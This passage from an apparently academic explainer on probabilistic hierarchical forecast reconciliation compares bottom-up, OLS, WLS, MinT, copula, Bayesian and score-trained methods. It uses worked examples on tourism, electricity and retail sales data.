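- the unadjusted base forecasts
- bottom-up with independent samples and bottom-up with reordered samples, each with and without the shift to the MinT means
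- two minimum-trace methods with log-normal distributions, one of which ignored correlations between series.

Without the shift, the bottom-up mean forecasts were worse than the base forecasts for medium-sized and large groups of homes at all times of day, and the bottom-up distributions for the totals were also poor. Reordering couldn't correct the mean forecasts, because it changes the spread of a sum but not its mean. The summed household forecasts tended to be higher than the direct forecasts of the totals, especially around 19:30, as one would expect if small biases were accumulating.

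The full algorithm had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the base forecasts for almost all group sizes and times of day, but was slightly worse for individual homes. During the day, reordering improved on independent sampling with the same means, but it made little difference at night. The full algorithm's 90% intervals for the totals also had particularly good coverage.

Comparing the two log-normal methods gives separate evidence on the effect of correlation. Their mean forecasts were of broadly similar quality, but the method that ignored correlations produced noticeably worse distributions for large groups. The gap was wider under a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to the tails, where the endpoints of a 90% interval lie.

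Ben Taieb and colleagues also simulated 1,000 hierarchies. Each had 100 bottom-level series, 25 totals for groups of four series, and a grand total. Errors were strongly correlated within groups and moderately correlated between them. The researchers compared each method's forecast samples with 1,000 draws from the true distribution. The three methods that ignored dependence did badly at the upper levels, whether the series had 500 observations or 10,000. Bottom-up with reordering did well with and without the MinT shift.

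In the simulation, the bottom-level models were of the right type, and estimating their parameters instead of using the true values made little difference at the upper levels. The main remaining problem was modelling the dependence between series correctly. In the electricity data from real households, the forecast means were also wrong, and correcting them required forecasts from higher levels.

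### A joint Bayesian model of the bottom level

Bertani and colleagues tried to improve the bottom-level forecasts themselves. Their model uses the past values of every series to predict every other series, so tourism in one region can depend on earlier tourism in its neighbours. It also estimates how the errors of all series are correlated within the same period.

The difficulty is the number of quantities to estimate. A model of 308 monthly series that uses the previous 12 months has 308 × 308 × 12 = 1,138,368 possible effects of past values and 47,278 correlations between errors, but eight years of monthly data contain only 29,568 observations. The method deals with this in four steps.

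1. A quick filter ranks the possible predictors of each series by how well each one predicts it alone, and keeps a fixed number, such as 12 or 24.
2. The model makes each series a linear function of its chosen predictors plus an error. The errors are jointly normal, with a covariance matrix that stays constant over time.
3. Prior distributions, which state what values are plausible before the data are considered, pull weak effects and correlations towards zero.
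4. A simulation algorithm draws many plausible sets of effects and covariances. For each set, the forecaster simulates the future of all bottom-level series together and sums the results.

The parameters differ from draw to draw, so the intervals include parameter uncertainty. Resampling the residuals of one fitted model leaves out that uncertainty.

### Results on simulated data, tourism and Walmart sales

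Bertani and colleagues first simulated 10,000 data sets with four bottom-level series, two subtotals and a total. Each series depended on its own past, on that of another series, or on both, and the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3. With 100 observations for fitting and forecasts up to eight steps ahead, the joint model had the best scores at every level. A version that assumed independent errors scored worse, and the gap widened at higher levels. Ordinary bottom-up, minimum trace and the copula method all scored much worse. However, the test favoured the joint model because it matched the process that generated the data, while the other three methods used base models that could not use the past of other series.

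The tourism data, a fairer test, cover 264 months of visitor nights in 77 Australian regions, split by four purposes of travel, giving 308 bottom-level series in a six-level hierarchy. Each model used eight years of data to forecast up to 12 months ahead from each of 157 starting dates. With 24 predictors per series, the joint model had energy scores at least 17% better than ordinary bottom-up at every level. Its scores were also better than those of minimum trace and the copula method, by at least 6% at every level and at least 10% on average across levels.

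Ordinary bottom-up uses neither the past of other series nor the correlation between errors, so the 17% reflects both. Comparing the joint model with the version that has independent errors comes closer to isolating the effect of the correlation, and the joint model was better by about 10% at most levels. Some of that difference may have another source, because the independent version also gave all the standardised series the same error variance.

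The Walmart data covered 65 months of sales of 149 hobby products, with each product's monthly sales also summed into two-month, quarterly and half-yearly totals. The joint model was best at every level except the half-year, where two other methods were slightly better. On average, it beat the best earlier methods by a small margin, at least 2%, and its own independent-error version by 26%. The half-yearly ranking is weak evidence because there were only 12 starting dates.

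These comparisons use the energy score, which measures interval quality only indirectly. A stock-control exercise on the Walmart data is closer to a coverage test. Bertani and colleagues considered a firm that uses each method's forecasts to set its orders and wants, for example, 95% confidence that no more than 15 of the 149 products will run out at once. Every method met such targets less often than intended, so all the joint forecasts were overconfident. The joint model came closest to the target in every case, while most of the others failed almost completely when the firm would accept only a few stockouts.

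Bertani and colleagues also fitted their joint model at every level of the tourism hierarchy and reconciled the results with minimum trace. This tended to improve the point forecasts but worsen the distributions. They suggest that reconciliation usually improves on bottom-up because the totals contain information about how their parts move together, and that a joint model already includes this information. They leave a proof to later work, and the better point forecasts suggest that the upper levels still contained useful information that the bottom-level model lacked.

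Fitting the joint model once to the 308 tourism series took 7.2 hours on a laptop, while many of the earlier methods take minutes. For hierarchies with thousands of series, Bertani and colleagues propose splitting the bottom level into groups, assuming independence between groups, and fitting each one separately. The independence assumption brings back some of the original problem for any total that spans several groups. If a forecaster split the 16 series in the earlier example into four groups of four, the estimated standard deviation of the total would be 5.5 instead of 9.4, and its 80% interval would cover 55% of outcomes.

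## Linear combination: OLS and minimum-trace weights

Linear combination brings back the upper-level forecasts that bottom-up ignores.

### Why the upper levels can help

Suppose tourism in each of 16 regions rises by 5 units every summer, while random fluctuations in each region have a standard deviation of 10. Because the rise is half the size of the noise, automatic model selection may well produce regional models with no seasonal pattern. In the national total, the rises add up to 80, but independent fluctuations partly cancel and have a standard deviation of only 40. A model of the total can therefore include a seasonal pattern that all 16 regional models omit. This advantage shrinks if the regions fluctuate together. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 94, which is again larger than the summer rise.

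Upper-level forecasts may also contain information that is not in the data. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, give the example of a finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments for the next four quarters and uses it to forecast government expenditure. Combination lets that knowledge improve the forecasts of GDP and its other components. It accepts base forecasts from any source, so some can be statistical and others based on judgement.

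Hyndman and colleagues compared OLS combination with bottom-up on simulated hierarchies of 15 series, eight of them at the bottom level. They fitted exponential smoothing models to 90 observations of each series and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. OLS combination had smaller errors than bottom-up for all 15 series. Its root mean squared error was 8% lower for the total and 12% to 13% lower for the bottom-level series.

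Hyndman and colleagues' results for Australian tourism were less favourable to OLS. With 56 bottom-level series, OLS had slightly smaller percentage errors than bottom-up for the country and for the four purposes of travel, but larger errors for the states (32.8% compared with 31.0%) and at the bottom level (45.2% compared with 41.7%). Overall, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. They attributed bottom-up's good performance to strong trends and seasonal patterns that were visible even in the bottom-level series.

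### The 2011 regression

Consider a total with two parts, A and B, and base forecasts of 100 for the total, 40 for A and 50 for B. The parts sum to 90, which leaves a gap of 10. In Hyndman and colleagues' regression, the unknowns are the expected future values of A and B:

- 100 = β<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub> + error
- 40 = β<sub>A</sub> + error
- 50 = β<sub>B</sub> + error

For any hierarchy, the regression is

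ŷ = Sβ + ε,

where ŷ holds the base forecasts of all series, β holds the unknown bottom-level means, and ε has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If Σ were known, generalised least squares would give the unbiased linear estimate of β with the smallest variance. It gives more weight to the more reliable forecasts and allows for correlations between their errors.

Ordinary least squares doesn't need Σ. It chooses the β that minimises the sum of the squared errors, which gives

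β̂ = (S′S)⁻¹S′ŷ.

In the example, the estimates are 43.3 for A and 53.3 for B, and the reconciled total is 96.7.

Hyndman and colleagues assumed that the errors add up as the data do, so Σ = SΩS′, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the bottom-level errors. They proved that generalised least squares then gives the OLS weights whatever Ω is. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and Shang argue in *hts*, which describes their forecasting software, that the assumption should hold approximately because any reasonable set of base forecasts nearly adds up.

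The weakness of this argument is that if the errors added up exactly, the base forecasts would too, and OLS and bottom-up would give the same forecasts. The choice between them matters only because part of the errors does not add up, and the assumption leaves that part out. OLS is also optimal if the errors in ε are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but this is a different assumption and needs separate justification.

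The OLS weights depend only on how the series add up. When a total has m parts and no levels in between, OLS takes the gap between the direct forecast of the total and the sum of the parts' forecasts, divides it by m + 1, and adjusts every forecast by that amount. With 77 regions, the national forecast moves by only 1/78 of the gap, even if it is as accurate as the sum of the regional forecasts.

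Equal adjustments can also be too large for small series. If the base forecasts are 90 for the total and 98 and 1 for its parts, OLS subtracts 3 from each part and forecasts −2 for the smaller one. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, give the same warning about a related method that leaves the total fixed and divides the gap between the total and the sum of its parts among the parts.

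### Why the data cannot reveal Σ

Generalised least squares would improve on OLS, but it requires an estimate of Σ. The errors in ε needed for that estimate are the differences between the base forecasts and the true means, which are never observed. Once the period is over, the forecaster knows how many tourists came to region A but still doesn't know the true mean.

The regression residuals show only part of ε, because the estimate of β includes any errors that add up across the hierarchy. In the three-series example, the residuals depend only on the gap, which equals the error for the total minus the errors for A and B. A long record of gaps gives an estimate of their variance, say 125. But Σ has six unknown entries (three variances and three covariances), and infinitely many combinations of them give a gap variance of 125.

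The best forecasts differ between these combinations. If all the variance came from the forecast of the total, it would be best to close the gap by lowering the total to 90, as bottom-up does. If it all came from the forecast of A, it would be best to raise A to 50 and leave the other two forecasts unchanged. The record of gaps would look the same in both cases.

In *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) concluded that Σ is impossible to estimate in practice. They replaced it with W, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Forecasters can estimate W because they eventually observe the outcomes and can calculate the errors. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with national accounting, where the true values of the components of national income never become known. Stone,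 Champernowne and Meade used similar adjustments in 1942 to make those components add up.

### The condition GS = I

Before minimising the trace, Wickramasuriya and colleagues restricted the weights to those that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. If the base forecasts are unbiased, their mean is Sβ, and the mean of the reconciled forecasts is SGSβ. Requiring GS = I, where I is the identity matrix, makes the two means equal for every β.

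The condition also means that reconciliation does not change forecasts that already add up. For example, the OLS forecast for A is one third of the forecast for the total, plus two thirds of the forecast for A, minus one third of the forecast for B. For coherent forecasts of 90, 40 and 50, this gives 30 + 26.7 − 16.7 = 40, the original forecast for A. A top-down method that always gives 40% of the total to A and 60% to B would change the forecasts for A and B to 36 and 54, which violates the condition.

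Nguyen and colleagues show that GS = I is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. Top-down forecasts can therefore be unbiased even though they fail this condition, contrary to what Hyndman and colleagues concluded. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, two series always have the same expected value, so assigning each one half of an unbiased forecast of the total gives unbiased forecasts. Top-down fails the condition because it would be biased for other values of β, which never occur in the example. Real regions seldom have expected values in fixed proportions, so the condition remains a sensible safeguard.

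### Minimising the trace

When GS = I, the reconciled forecast errors are SG times the base forecast errors, and their covariance matrix is SGWG′S′. The trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the sum of the error variances of all the series. The minimum-trace method (MinT) chooses the G that makes this sum as small as possible, subject to GS = I. The solution is

G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹.

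*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) gives a short proof.

1. Any other G that satisfies the condition equals the MinT weights plus some matrix A with AS = 0.
2. Substituting this sum into SGWG′S′ gives the MinT covariance matrix, two cross terms and the extra term SAWA′S′.
3. The cross terms contain AS, so they are zero.
4. The diagonal entries of the extra term are variances, so they cannot be negative.

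The proof shows that the MinT weights minimise the error variance of each series separately, as well as the sum of these variances. The same weights are therefore best for a forecaster who cares mostly about the national total and for one who cares mostly about the regions. However, *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) points out that this optimality requires W to be known, and in practice forecasters estimate it from past errors.

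The four methods differ only in G:

| Method | G | Information about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | [0 \| I] | None |
| OLS | (S′S)⁻¹S′ | None |
| WLS | (S′Λ⁻¹S)⁻¹S′Λ⁻¹ | The error variance of each series |
| MinT | (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ | All error variances and covariances |

In the bottom-up row, the zeros remove the upper-level forecasts and the identity matrix copies the bottom-level ones. Λ is W with the covariances set to zero. Replacing W with the identity matrix in the MinT formula gives OLS. All four choices satisfy GS = I, so with the true W, MinT's error variances are no higher than those of the other three.

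### Three forecasts, four answers

Suppose the base forecast errors in the example are uncorrelated, with variances of 25 for the total, 36 for A and 64 for B. The last column of the table gives the trace, the sum of the three error variances.

| Method | Total | A | B | Sum of error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 40 | 50 | 125.0 |
| Bottom-up | 90 | 40 | 50 | 200.0 |
| OLS | 96.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
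| MinT | 98.0 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 76.9 |

WLS gives the same forecasts as MinT here because there are no correlations for it to ignore.

Bottom-up closes the whole gap by lowering the total from 100 to 90. This discards the most reliable of the three forecasts, which has an error variance of 25, and replaces it with a sum whose error variance is 36 + 64 = 100. OLS divides the gap equally, subtracting 3.3 from the total and adding 3.3 to each part.

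MinT divides the gap according to how much each forecast is likely to have contributed to it. The gap has a variance of 25 + 36 + 64 = 125, so the total accounts for 20% of the variance, A for 29% and B for 51%. MinT therefore lowers the total by 2.0 and raises A by 2.9 and B by 5.1. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) writes the general formula as the base forecasts plus a linear combination of the gaps. Nguyen and colleagues show that the shares for the bottom-level series are also the coefficients from a regression of their past forecast errors on past gaps.

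OLS and MinT both average two forecasts of each series but weight them differently. The direct forecast is the series' own base forecast, and the indirect forecast comes from the other two series. For A, the indirect forecast is 100 − 50 = 50, with a variance of 25 + 64 = 89.

| Series | Direct forecast (variance) | Indirect forecast (variance) | OLS weight on direct | MinT weight on direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
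| Total | 100 (25) | 90 (100) | 67% | 80% |
| A | 40 (36) | 50 (89) | 67% | 71% |
| B | 50 (64) | 60 (61) | 67% | 49% |

When errors are uncorrelated, MinT weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its error variance. B's own forecast is so unreliable that it gets slightly less weight than the total's forecast minus A's.

The fixed OLS weights work well here, but if the direct forecast of the total had an error variance above 200 instead of 25, OLS would have a larger sum of error variances than bottom-up. MinT would put less weight on that forecast and would still have the smallest sum.

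### What the covariances add

Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proved that the 2019 MinT derivation gives the same weights as the 2011 regression fitted by generalised least squares, even though MinT uses W where generalised least squares uses Σ. A base forecast error arises partly because the forecast misses the true mean and partly because the outcome differs from that mean by chance. The chance part adds up across the hierarchy, so it increases the entries of W but contributes nothing to the gaps, and it cancels out of the weights. MinT therefore gives the generalised least squares weights without an estimate of Σ.

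This result also changes the assumption behind OLS. Suppose each of the three base forecasts misses its true mean by an independent error with a variance of 1, and A and B vary around their means with independent variances of 36 and 64. The base forecast errors then have variances of 101, 37 and 65. But the gap comes only from the errors in the means, which have equal variances, so the correct MinT weights are the OLS weights and the total is again 96.7.

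WLS mistakenly treats the total as by far the least reliable forecast and lowers it to 95.0, because it uses the variances of 101, 37 and 65 but ignores the covariances. The covariances would show that most of the total's error is the sum of the chance variation in A and B. Using the variances without the covariances therefore does not always bring the weights closer to the optimum.

### Orthogonal and oblique projection

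With three series, each set of forecasts is a point in three-dimensional space. The coherent points, where the total equals A plus B, form a plane, and the base forecasts (100, 40, 50) are not on it. The condition GS = I makes SG a projection, which leaves points on the plane unchanged and moves other points onto it in a direction that depends on the method.

OLS moves the forecasts the shortest distance to the plane, 5.8, at right angles to it, so it is an orthogonal projection. Bottom-up moves them 10, parallel to the axis for the total, because it leaves A and B unchanged. MinT moves them 6.2 and changes the less reliable forecasts more. Bottom-up and MinT both move the forecasts at a slant to the plane in this example, so they are oblique projections.

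MinT moves the forecasts the shortest distance under a different measure, in which each axis is in standard deviations of that series' forecast error. With standard deviations of 5, 6 and 8, MinT moves the forecasts 0.89 units, OLS 0.96 and bottom-up 2. When the errors are correlated, the measure must also account for the correlations.

OLS never increases the sum of squared errors across the hierarchy. The actual outcome always lies on the plane, and the nearest point on the plane to the base forecasts is at least as close to the outcome as the base forecasts were. MinT guarantees an improvement only on average. If the outcome in the example is 97 for the total, 52 for A and 45 for B, the sum of squared errors is 178 for the base forecasts, 145 for OLS and 187 for MinT. MinT does worst here because it raised B's forecast the most, and B turned out lower than its base forecast.

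The OLS guarantee covers the sum of squared errors across all series, so individual forecasts can still get worse. For example, if the total turns out to be 90 and the regions 40 and 50, the regional base forecasts were exactly right and OLS makes both of them worse. Despite the guarantee, OLS can also be less accurate than MinT on average over many periods. Wickramasuriya proved that, with the true W, the mean squared error of MinT is no higher than that of OLS or the base forecasts for any series.

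### When the base forecasts use different information

That comparison assumes unbiased base forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this assumption is much stronger than it sounds, because it requires the errors to be unpredictable from the past of every series in the hierarchy. Most studies forecast each series from its own past alone. If last month's tourism in one region helps predict this month's tourism in another, those forecasts don't meet the requirement, even if each is the best possible forecast from its own series.

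In one simulation, two series depended on a shared, unobserved factor and added up to a total. When each base forecast used only its own series' past, the sum of mean squared errors was 8.60 for the base forecasts, 8.58 for OLS and 8.57 for MinT. Reconciliation barely helped because the three base forecasts contained almost the same information.

In another version, the forecaster of one bottom-level series knew the next value of the shared factor. The sum was 7.78 for the base forecasts and 7.51 for OLS, but 4.34 for MinT, close to the minimum of 4. MinT could use the gap to correct the two uninformed forecasts. The OLS weights are fixed, so they could not adjust for one forecast being much better.

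A forecaster can use the remaining information by dropping the constraint GS = I and regressing each series' past outcomes on the past base forecasts of all series. The resulting forecasts still add up because every regression uses the same predictors. In the same simulation, this reduced the sum to 3.95, which matches the minimum apart from simulation error. Wickramasuriya proved that, with known moments, the unconstrained weights give every series a mean squared error no higher than MinT's.

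However, the unconstrained regression has many more coefficients to estimate. In Wickramasuriya's simulation of 43 series, with 100 observations for fitting and mostly positive error correlations, the regression increased the overall mean squared error by 9.2% relative to the base forecasts. MinT, with an estimate of W that shrank the covariances towards zero, reduced it by 17.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues controlled this problem with a penalty on large coefficients and tested the method on monthly tourism data for 112 Australian series. With ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and errors, their best variant reduced the national mean squared error by 6.3% on average over horizons of 1 to 12 months. The standard combinations hardly improved the national forecasts. The 6.3% probably overstates the improvement a forecaster could expect, because it comes from the best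 of several variants compared on the same test data.

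## Turning combination weights into prediction intervals

Combination weights fix the centres of the new intervals, but the widths also depend on the covariances of the base forecast errors.

Panagiotelis and colleagues define the reconciled probability of any set of coherent outcomes as the base probability of all the values, coherent or not, that the weights map into that set. In the three-series example, OLS maps both 100 for the total, 40 for A and 50 for B, and 98, 42 and 52, to 96.7, 43.3 and 53.3, so both count towards the probability of any set containing that outcome. Under bottom-up, the reconciled probability that A lies between 40 and 45 and B between 50 and 55 is the base probability of the same event, whatever the base forecast for the total.

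There are several ways to compute intervals from the weights. Some give the quantiles of this distribution and some don't.

### Applying the weights to the endpoints

The simplest idea is to treat the lower endpoints of the base intervals as one set of forecasts and the upper endpoints as another, and to apply the weights to each set. With standard deviations of 5, 6 and 8, the 80% base intervals are 93.6 to 106.4 for the total, 32.3 to 47.7 for A and 39.7 to 60.3 for B. OLS weights then give these results:

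| Series | Half-width from weighted endpoints | Correct half-width | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10.3 | 6.0 | 97% |
| A | 3.8 | 6.5 | 55% |
| B | 6.4 | 7.6 | 72% |

The interval for the total is much too wide, for the same reason that summed endpoints are too wide under bottom-up. The regional intervals are too narrow because some of their weights are negative. The OLS forecast for A subtracts a third of the forecast for B, so this method also subtracts a third of B's half-width. But a forecast's uncertainty adds to that of the result whether its weight is positive or negative. If B's standard deviation were 20 instead of 8, the calculated lower endpoint for A would be above the upper one.

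Hu and Kang prove that, for any quantile other than the median, weighting the base quantiles is correct for every base distribution if and only if each reconciled forecast uses at most one base forecast, with a positive weight. The bottom-level forecasts under bottom-up meet this condition, but the forecasts for sums of several series don't. Weighted quantiles are also correct if the base forecasts always rise and fall together and no weight is negative.

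In the tourism data, the minimum-trace (MinT) weights for every state and region included negative values. The two ways of computing the 95% quantile typically differed by 38% of the correct 90% interval's width for the states and by 11% for the regions, where the error arises only with combination.

Jeon et al. (2019) use a version of this method. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Zhang, Li and Kang, 2023) describes three ways in which Jeon et al. arranged simulated values before applying the weights. The "stack" and "random" arrangements put separately drawn values side by side, which assumes little or no dependence between series. The "rank" arrangement sorts each series' draws and groups the smallest values from all series together, then the second smallest, and so on.

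Panagiotelis and colleagues point out that reconciling ranked draws is equivalent to reconciling quantiles. The results add up, but they imply that all the series have their worst outcomes at the same time. Panagiotelis and colleagues suggest that ranking may have worked well for Jeon and co-authors only because the series in that study were highly dependent.

Another approach is to train the quantile forecasts to add up. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) does this by penalizing quantiles that fail to sum, which brings them closer to adding up but loses some accuracy.

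### Applying the weights to every simulated future

The weights can instead go on whole simulated futures, each with one value for every series.

1. Draw a value for every series from the base forecast distribution. Suppose the first draw is 104 for the total, 37 for A and 55 for B.
2. Apply the weights to that draw as if it were a set of point forecasts. The gap is 12, so OLS subtracts 4 from the total and adds 4 to each part, which gives 100, 41 and 59.
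3. Repeat this thousands of times, with the same weights each time.
4. For each series, take the 10% and 90% quantiles of its adjusted values as its 80% interval.

Every adjusted draw adds up, so the distribution is coherent. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that the adjusted draws are a sample from the reconciled distribution as they define it. This follows because an adjusted draw falls in a given set exactly when the original draw was a value that the weights map into that set, so the two events have the same probability.

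The result doesn't require normal errors or particular weights. It keeps forecasting separate from reconciliation, so the base draws can come from exponential smoothing, a neural network or past residuals.

The spread of the upper-level forecasts also affects the result, so a precise national forecast shifts and narrows the regional intervals. In Ben Taieb and colleagues' copula method, the upper-level forecasts adjust only the means. Panagiotelis and colleagues add that this method needs as many draws as there are past observations, which is a problem for short series.

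### Drawing the errors independently or together

The theorem guarantees a sample from the reconciled version of whatever base distribution the forecaster supplied. If that distribution has the wrong dependence between series, the intervals will generally be wrong too.

Panagiotelis and colleagues compare four ways of making one-step-ahead base draws. Two assume normal errors and draw the series either separately or together, using the full covariance matrix of the residuals. The other two reuse past residuals, drawing them either separately for each series or from a single past date for all series. The single-date method works as it does for bottom-up, except that each draw also includes the residuals of the totals.

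Those extra residuals are strongly related to the others, and drawing them independently removes this relationship. When region A has an unexpectedly good month, so does the national total, and both base forecasts are too low.

In the earlier example, the base error variances are 101, 37 and 65, and the best weights are the OLS weights. Reconciliation can reduce the small errors in the means but can't remove the chance variation in A and B, so the reconciled total has an error variance of 100.7 and a standard deviation of 10.0.

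Joint draws reproduce that figure. Independent draws give

(2/3)² × 101 + (1/3)² × 37 + (1/3)² × 65 = 56.2,

or a standard deviation of 7.5. The nominal 80% interval for the total then covers only 66% of outcomes. The calculation treats the direct forecast of the total and the sum of the regional forecasts as two independent pieces of evidence whose errors partly cancel, when both mostly miss for the same reason.

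The weights are correct in both cases. A forecaster who carefully estimates the covariances to compute MinT weights but then samples each series separately therefore loses much of the benefit for the intervals.

### The closed form for normal errors

If the base forecasts are jointly normal, simulation is unnecessary. A linear combination of jointly normal variables is normal, so base forecasts with mean ŷ and error covariance W give a reconciled distribution with

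- mean SGŷ
- covariance SGWG′S′.

The standard deviations are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, and they give the intervals in the usual way. Panagiotelis and colleagues extend the result to all elliptical distributions, which include the normal and Student's t and whose points of equal density form ellipses.

OLS weights don't depend on W, but OLS intervals do, so the forecaster has to estimate W after all.

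Longer horizons cause a similar difficulty. To avoid estimating a new matrix for every horizon, forecasters often assume that the covariance h steps ahead is the one-step matrix multiplied by a single number k. Because k cancels out of the MinT weights, forecasters who need only point forecasts can ignore it. But it remains in the variance, as Corani and colleagues note. If k is 4, every interval is twice as wide as it would be if k were 1.

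Corani and colleagues knew of no earlier work on choosing k, so they tried both k = h, where the variance grows in proportion to the horizon, and k = 1, where it stays constant. On yearly Australian infant deaths, k = h gave better energy scores for every method. The evidence from monthly tourism is less clear, because they write that k = 1 was better for all methods, but in their table of scores this is true only of bottom-up, and k = h was slightly better for the minimum-trace method.

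### Intervals for the three series

The base errors in the three-series example are uncorrelated, with variances of 25, 36 and 64, so each reconciled variance is a sum of squared weights times variances. For the total:

- Bottom-up: 36 + 64 = 100, a standard deviation of 10.
- OLS: (2/3)² × 25 + (1/3)² × 36 + (1/3)² × 64 = 22.2, a standard deviation of 4.71.
- MinT: 0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 36 + 0.2² × 64 = 20, a standard deviation of 4.47.

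The same calculation for all three series gives these 80% intervals:

| Method | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 93.6 to 106.4 | 32.3 to 47.7 | 39.7 to 60.3 |
| Bottom-up | 77.2 to 102.8 | 32.3 to 47.7 | 39.7 to 60.3 |
| OLS | 90.6 to 102.7 | 36.8 to 49.9 | 45.7 to 60.9 |
| MinT | 92.3 to 103.7 | 36.4 to 49.4 | 48.0 to 62.3 |

The bottom-up interval for the total is more than twice as wide as the OLS and MinT intervals because bottom-up summation does not use the best of the three forecasts. The OLS and MinT intervals are much closer in width to each other than to the bottom-up interval. If the assumed variances and zero correlations are right, every interval in the table covers 80% of outcomes, so the narrower ones are more informative.

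Combination also changes the correlation between the regional errors. The base errors of A and B are uncorrelated, but after MinT their correlation is −0.65. The forecast of the total constrains the sum of the regions much more than the split between them, so if A turns out higher than forecast, B probably turns out lower. Calculating the total's standard deviation from the two MinT regional intervals in the table as if their errors were independent would give 7.5 instead of 4.47.

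The base intervals' widths need to change as well as their centres. If only the centres move to the reconciled forecasts, MinT gives B an interval of 44.9 to 65.4, which is 43% too wide. Hu and Kang show that, for normal forecasts, this shift is the smallest change to the base distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes the means add up. But the individual draws still don't add up, and the widths don't reflect the information in the other series.

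### Conditioning on the sums

Corani and colleagues derive the MinT intervals differently, using Bayes' rule. They treat the bottom-level forecasts as a prior distribution, which describes what the forecaster believes before seeing the upper-level forecasts. They treat each upper-level forecast as a noisy measurement of a sum of bottom-level values, and use Bayes' rule to update the prior with these measurements.

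In the example, the regional forecasts imply a total of 90 with a variance of 36 + 64 = 100. The direct forecast of 100 is a measurement of the total with a noise variance of 25.

1. The forecaster compares the measurement with the prior and finds a difference of 10.
2. The prior accounts for 100/(100 + 25) = 80% of the combined variance, so the forecast of the total moves 80% of the way to the measurement, from 90 to 98.
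3. The variance of the total falls by the same proportion, from 100 to 20.
4. A accounts for 36/125 of the combined variance, so its forecast rises by 2.9 to 42.9 and its variance falls from 36 to 25.6. B rises by 5.1 in the same way.

These are the MinT forecasts and variances. If the direct forecast of the total had no noise, MinT would adjust the regional forecasts to sum to it exactly. If the direct forecast were very noisy, MinT would hardly change them, and the result would be close to bottom-up.

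Corani and colleagues prove that the weights equal the MinT weights in general, provided the calculation allows the measurement noise to be correlated with the bottom-level values. In their example of such correlation, a special event raises most series at once, so bottom-level values are unexpectedly high and upper-level forecasts are too low. Their simpler variant assumes no such correlation. In the example with base error variances of 101, 37 and 65, it would give a standard deviation of 7.1 for the total instead of the true 10.0, much the same mistake as drawing the series independently.

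*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) expresses the same idea by defining the reconciled distribution of the bottom level as its base distribution given that the gap is zero. To approximate this by simulation, the forecaster can take 100,000 independent draws from the three base forecasts and keep only the roughly 2,400 whose total is within 0.5 of A + B. The remaining totals have a mean of about 98 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The sample method instead keeps all 100,000 draws and moves each one onto the coherent plane.

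For normal forecasts, adjusting every draw with the MinT weights gives exactly the same distribution as keeping only the coherent draws, as Hu and Kang also show. The two methods can give different distributions when the forecasts are not normal. In Hu and Kang's example, two stores have independent, skewed demand, with means of 40 and 60 and variances of 400 and 100. Management then supplies a total of 85. Weights based on the variances give forecasts of 28.0 and 57.0, while conditioning on that total gives 27.5 and 57.5.

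The difference here is small, but conditioning also avoids creating negative or fractional sales, because it only selects or reweights outcomes that were already possible under the base forecasts.

### Learning the weights from a score

MinT chooses the weights that minimise the error variances of the point forecasts. Panagiotelis and colleagues propose choosing them instead by the quality of the whole reconciled distribution. They drop the condition GS = I and add a vector of shifts d, so that each draw ŷ becomes S(d + Gŷ). They search for the G and d with the lowest total energy score on past data.

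1. For each of a series of past dates, fit the base models to the data available then and store their forecast distributions. The simulations used 250 dates.
2. Start with the OLS weights and no shifts.
3. Take a few hundred draws from each stored distribution, reconcile them with the current weights and shifts, and compute the energy score against what actually happened.
4. Work out how the score would respond to a small change in each weight and shift, and move them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.
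5. Take fresh draws and repeat until the changes become negligible.

This is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The forecaster can replace the energy score with another proper score that can be computed from draws, such as the variogram score, or give recent dates more weight.

Gamakumara, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2018) first announced the theorem that justifies allowing shifts and free weights, in *Probabilisitic forecasts in hierarchical time series*. If the true distribution and the base forecast belong to the same elliptical family, some linear map turns the base forecast into the true distribution, however wrong the forecast's means and covariances are.

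With one series, suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the base forecast is normal with mean 90 and standard deviation 5. The forecaster can recover the true distribution by doubling every draw and subtracting 80. With several series, G rescales the draws and corrects their correlations, while d corrects the means. So even independent base draws could in principle lead to correct joint intervals.

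Choosing "double and subtract 80" requires already knowing the true mean and standard deviation. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but the forecaster still has to estimate them from past forecasts and hope that the base models keep making the same kinds of mistake. The weights also can't correct the shape of the distribution, since stretching and shifting a symmetric forecast leaves it symmetric.

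Weights that satisfy GS = I can recover the true distribution only in more limited cases. For example, if the base draws are correct except for extra noise in the total, bottom-up summation removes that noise by discarding the draws for the total.

There are also many free weights to choose. The seven-series hierarchy has 28, plus four shifts. Panagiotelis and colleagues' application to Australian electricity generation has 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level, which means choosing 360 weights and shifts using only 56 days of scores.

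### Software

Most of these methods are available in free R packages. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes FoReco, in which `csmvn()` applies the normal closed form and `cssmp()` reconciles simulated draws one by one. The forecaster supplies the base forecasts or draws, which can come from any other program.

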